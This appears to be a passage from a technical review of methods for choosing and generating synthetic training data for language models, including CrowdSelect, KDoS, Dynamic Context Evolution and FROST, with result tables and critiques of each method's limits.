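Choosing examples at random within clusters gave more than half of CrowdSelect's gain on Arena-Hard with 10 clusters, and more than three quarters with 30. On MT-Bench, it gave about an eighth of the gain with 10 clusters and about half with 30. A developer without answers from 19 models could therefore get much of the benefit from clustering alone, as the earlier results on choosing one example per cluster also suggest.

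The method did not help every model on both tests. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored 7.14 on MT-Bench before this training and 7.13 after it. Li, Yang and colleagues chose the weights for the three ratings by comparing trained models, which may inflate the final scores. All the main results come from a language-model judge. They are averages, so they don't show whether the method helps with rare requests.

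### Accepting what the pool lacks

Diversity rules can also guide generation. Jung and colleagues clustered the existing examples by gradient, generated new ones, and kept only those that fell in the smaller clusters. Their models kept improving beyond 100,000 examples, while ordinary generation and generation with personas stopped helping between 50,000 and 100,000. For mathematics, they also required at least two of three solutions to agree on the answer. This filter could remove some of the hard problems most needed in the small clusters.

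Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, use a method called KDoS to select generated questions about facts from Wikipedia. KDoS first accepts every question that passes a quality filter. As the pool nears its intended size, KDoS compares the average distance of its questions from the centre with a target. It then gives priority to new questions far from the centre if the pool is too concentrated, or near the centre if the pool is too spread out.

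The table compares KDoS with random generation and with a rule that favours questions with high perplexity. It shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-4B answered correctly after training. The last three tests cover less common facts.

| Test | Random | High perplexity | KDoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 26.1 | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| TriviaQA | 32.8 | 38.5 | 39.3 |
| Natural Questions | 18.0 | 19.9 | 21.6 |
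| SimpleQA | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.7 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| EntityQuestions | 12.1 | 15.2 | 16.4 |

KDoS outscored the high-perplexity rule by an average of 2.8 points on the first three tests, which cover common facts, but by only 0.6 on the last three, which cover less common ones. Compared with random generation, though, it raised average accuracy on the less common facts by nearly a third, from 8.3% to 10.8%.

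A single average distance also can't identify which subjects are missing. For example, if half of a pool's questions lie at −1 on a line and half at 1, their average distance from the centre, 0, is 1. The average is also 1 if the questions are spread evenly from −2 to 2. KDoS would treat these pools alike, although the first has no questions near −2, 0 or 2.

Errors are a risk here too, because a question may be far from the centre just because it is garbled. In one run, 39% of about 2.16 million new questions had quality defects, such as being badly formed or having a wrong answer. Removing the quality filter lowered the overall score only from 22.8 to 21.7, so the model performed nearly as well despite many of these defects. The results don't show whether the defects were more common among the distant questions.

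### Rejecting predictable ideas

A model that generates examples in separate batches tends to repeat itself, because it has no access to earlier batches. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write exam questions in 200 batches. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50.

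Dynamic Context Evolution combines three steps to prevent this. For each idea, the model estimates the probability that another model would propose the same thing, and the method rejects the idea if the estimate is 10% or higher. It then rejects ideas whose embeddings are too close to one already accepted. Finally, it rewrites the prompt for each batch to steer the model towards neglected categories.

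Lingo and Chhajer tested whether the first two steps reject different ideas by applying both rules to 1,000 unfiltered ideas for sustainable packaging. The first rule would have rejected 852 as predictable, and 826 of these were not near-duplicates. The two rules clearly remove different ideas, but the overlap had to be small because only 30 of the 1,000 were near-duplicates. The first rule would have rejected 26 of those 30 (87%), about the same rate as for the other ideas, so predictability was almost unrelated to duplication in this sample.

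The model's probability estimates may not mean much. When the prompt asked for ideas with a probability below 10%, the full method accepted 950 of 1,000, and the published duplicate rejection rate accounts for the other 50. With the threshold in the prompt, the model apparently assigned nearly every idea an estimate below it. In the unfiltered sample, the estimates also had a correlation of only −0.065 with distance from the centre of the ideas.

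Even a filter that perfectly identified and removed predictable examples could be wrong for training data. Users often ask ordinary questions, and a dataset without predictable examples would have a selection bias against common cases.

Lingo and Chhajer also trained small classifiers to sort the ideas into five categories. On packaging ideas, the F1 score was 19.3% with their method and 17.1% with plain generation. On exam questions, it was 12.7% with their method and 83.8% with plain generation, but their method left only 54 training examples, compared with 355. A looser duplicate rule left 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%. They tested each classifier on a held-out part of its own dataset, so repetitive data could have made the test easier, and the scores are weak evidence about which data is better for training.

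### Usefulness for real data

A different example isn't necessarily a useful one. FROST, the method in *Let Training Guide Selection*, estimates usefulness by comparing the gradients of generated examples with those of real ones. If $g$ is the gradient of a generated example and $\hat{R}$ is a running average of gradients from real training data, its score is

$$u = \hat{R} \cdot g.$$

A positive score means that a small training step on the generated example should also reduce the model's error on the real data. The scores change as the model learns.

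FROST filters in two stages. It first compares each batch's average score with those of recent batches, and keeps the whole batch if the average is in a moderate range. From any other batch, it removes roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of the examples, along with any that have unusually high scores. Very high scores are not always a good sign. In a test with images, accuracy peaked early when training on the highest-scoring batches, but after 30 steps it was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches with moderate scores.

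The main language test trained a small Qwen model to turn questions into database queries, using 8,659 human-written examples and 34,636 generated ones. Every version kept all the human-written examples. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result.

| Generated examples used | Share dropped | All questions | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57.1 | 43.7 | 30.7 |
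| All | 0% | 64.8 | 56.9 | 39.2 |
| Random selection | 20.4% | 64.1 | 51.7 | 38.6 |
| Batch stage only | 80.0% | 60.7 | 53.4 | 33.7 |
| Example stage only | 32.2% | 63.1 | 56.3 | 36.1 |
| FROST | 20.4% | 65.7 | 54.6 | 42.8 |

FROST did best on the extra-hard questions, well ahead of either stage alone. But each stage alone dropped more data than FROST, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of combining them. On the hard questions, however, the example stage alone did better than FROST, and using all the generated data did better still.

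The differences are also small enough in absolute terms that either could be due to chance. With FROST, the model correctly answered six more of the test's 166 extra-hard questions than with all the generated data, and four fewer of the 174 hard ones.

FROST can also inherit gaps from the real data. Suppose 95% of the real examples are of a common kind, 5% are of a rare kind, and the two kinds have gradients of equal size in unrelated directions. A good generated example of the common kind then scores 0.95, and an equally good one of the rare kind scores 0.05. The rare example is more likely to be in the lowest quarter of its batch, and an example of a kind missing from the real data would score 0. This bias may weaken during training, because gradients for the common kind shrink as the model learns it.

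An experiment with advertising data illustrates the risk. The real examples counted a purchase only if the system could link it to an advert, while the generated examples came from purchases it could not link because of privacy limits. Compared with training on real data alone, adding all the generated data raised the paper's error measure by 0.211%, while adding only the examples FROST selected lowered it by 0.096%. But if people whose purchases can't be linked behave differently, FROST could discard the examples that reflect this, and a test on real data that also fails to count those purchases would not reveal the loss.
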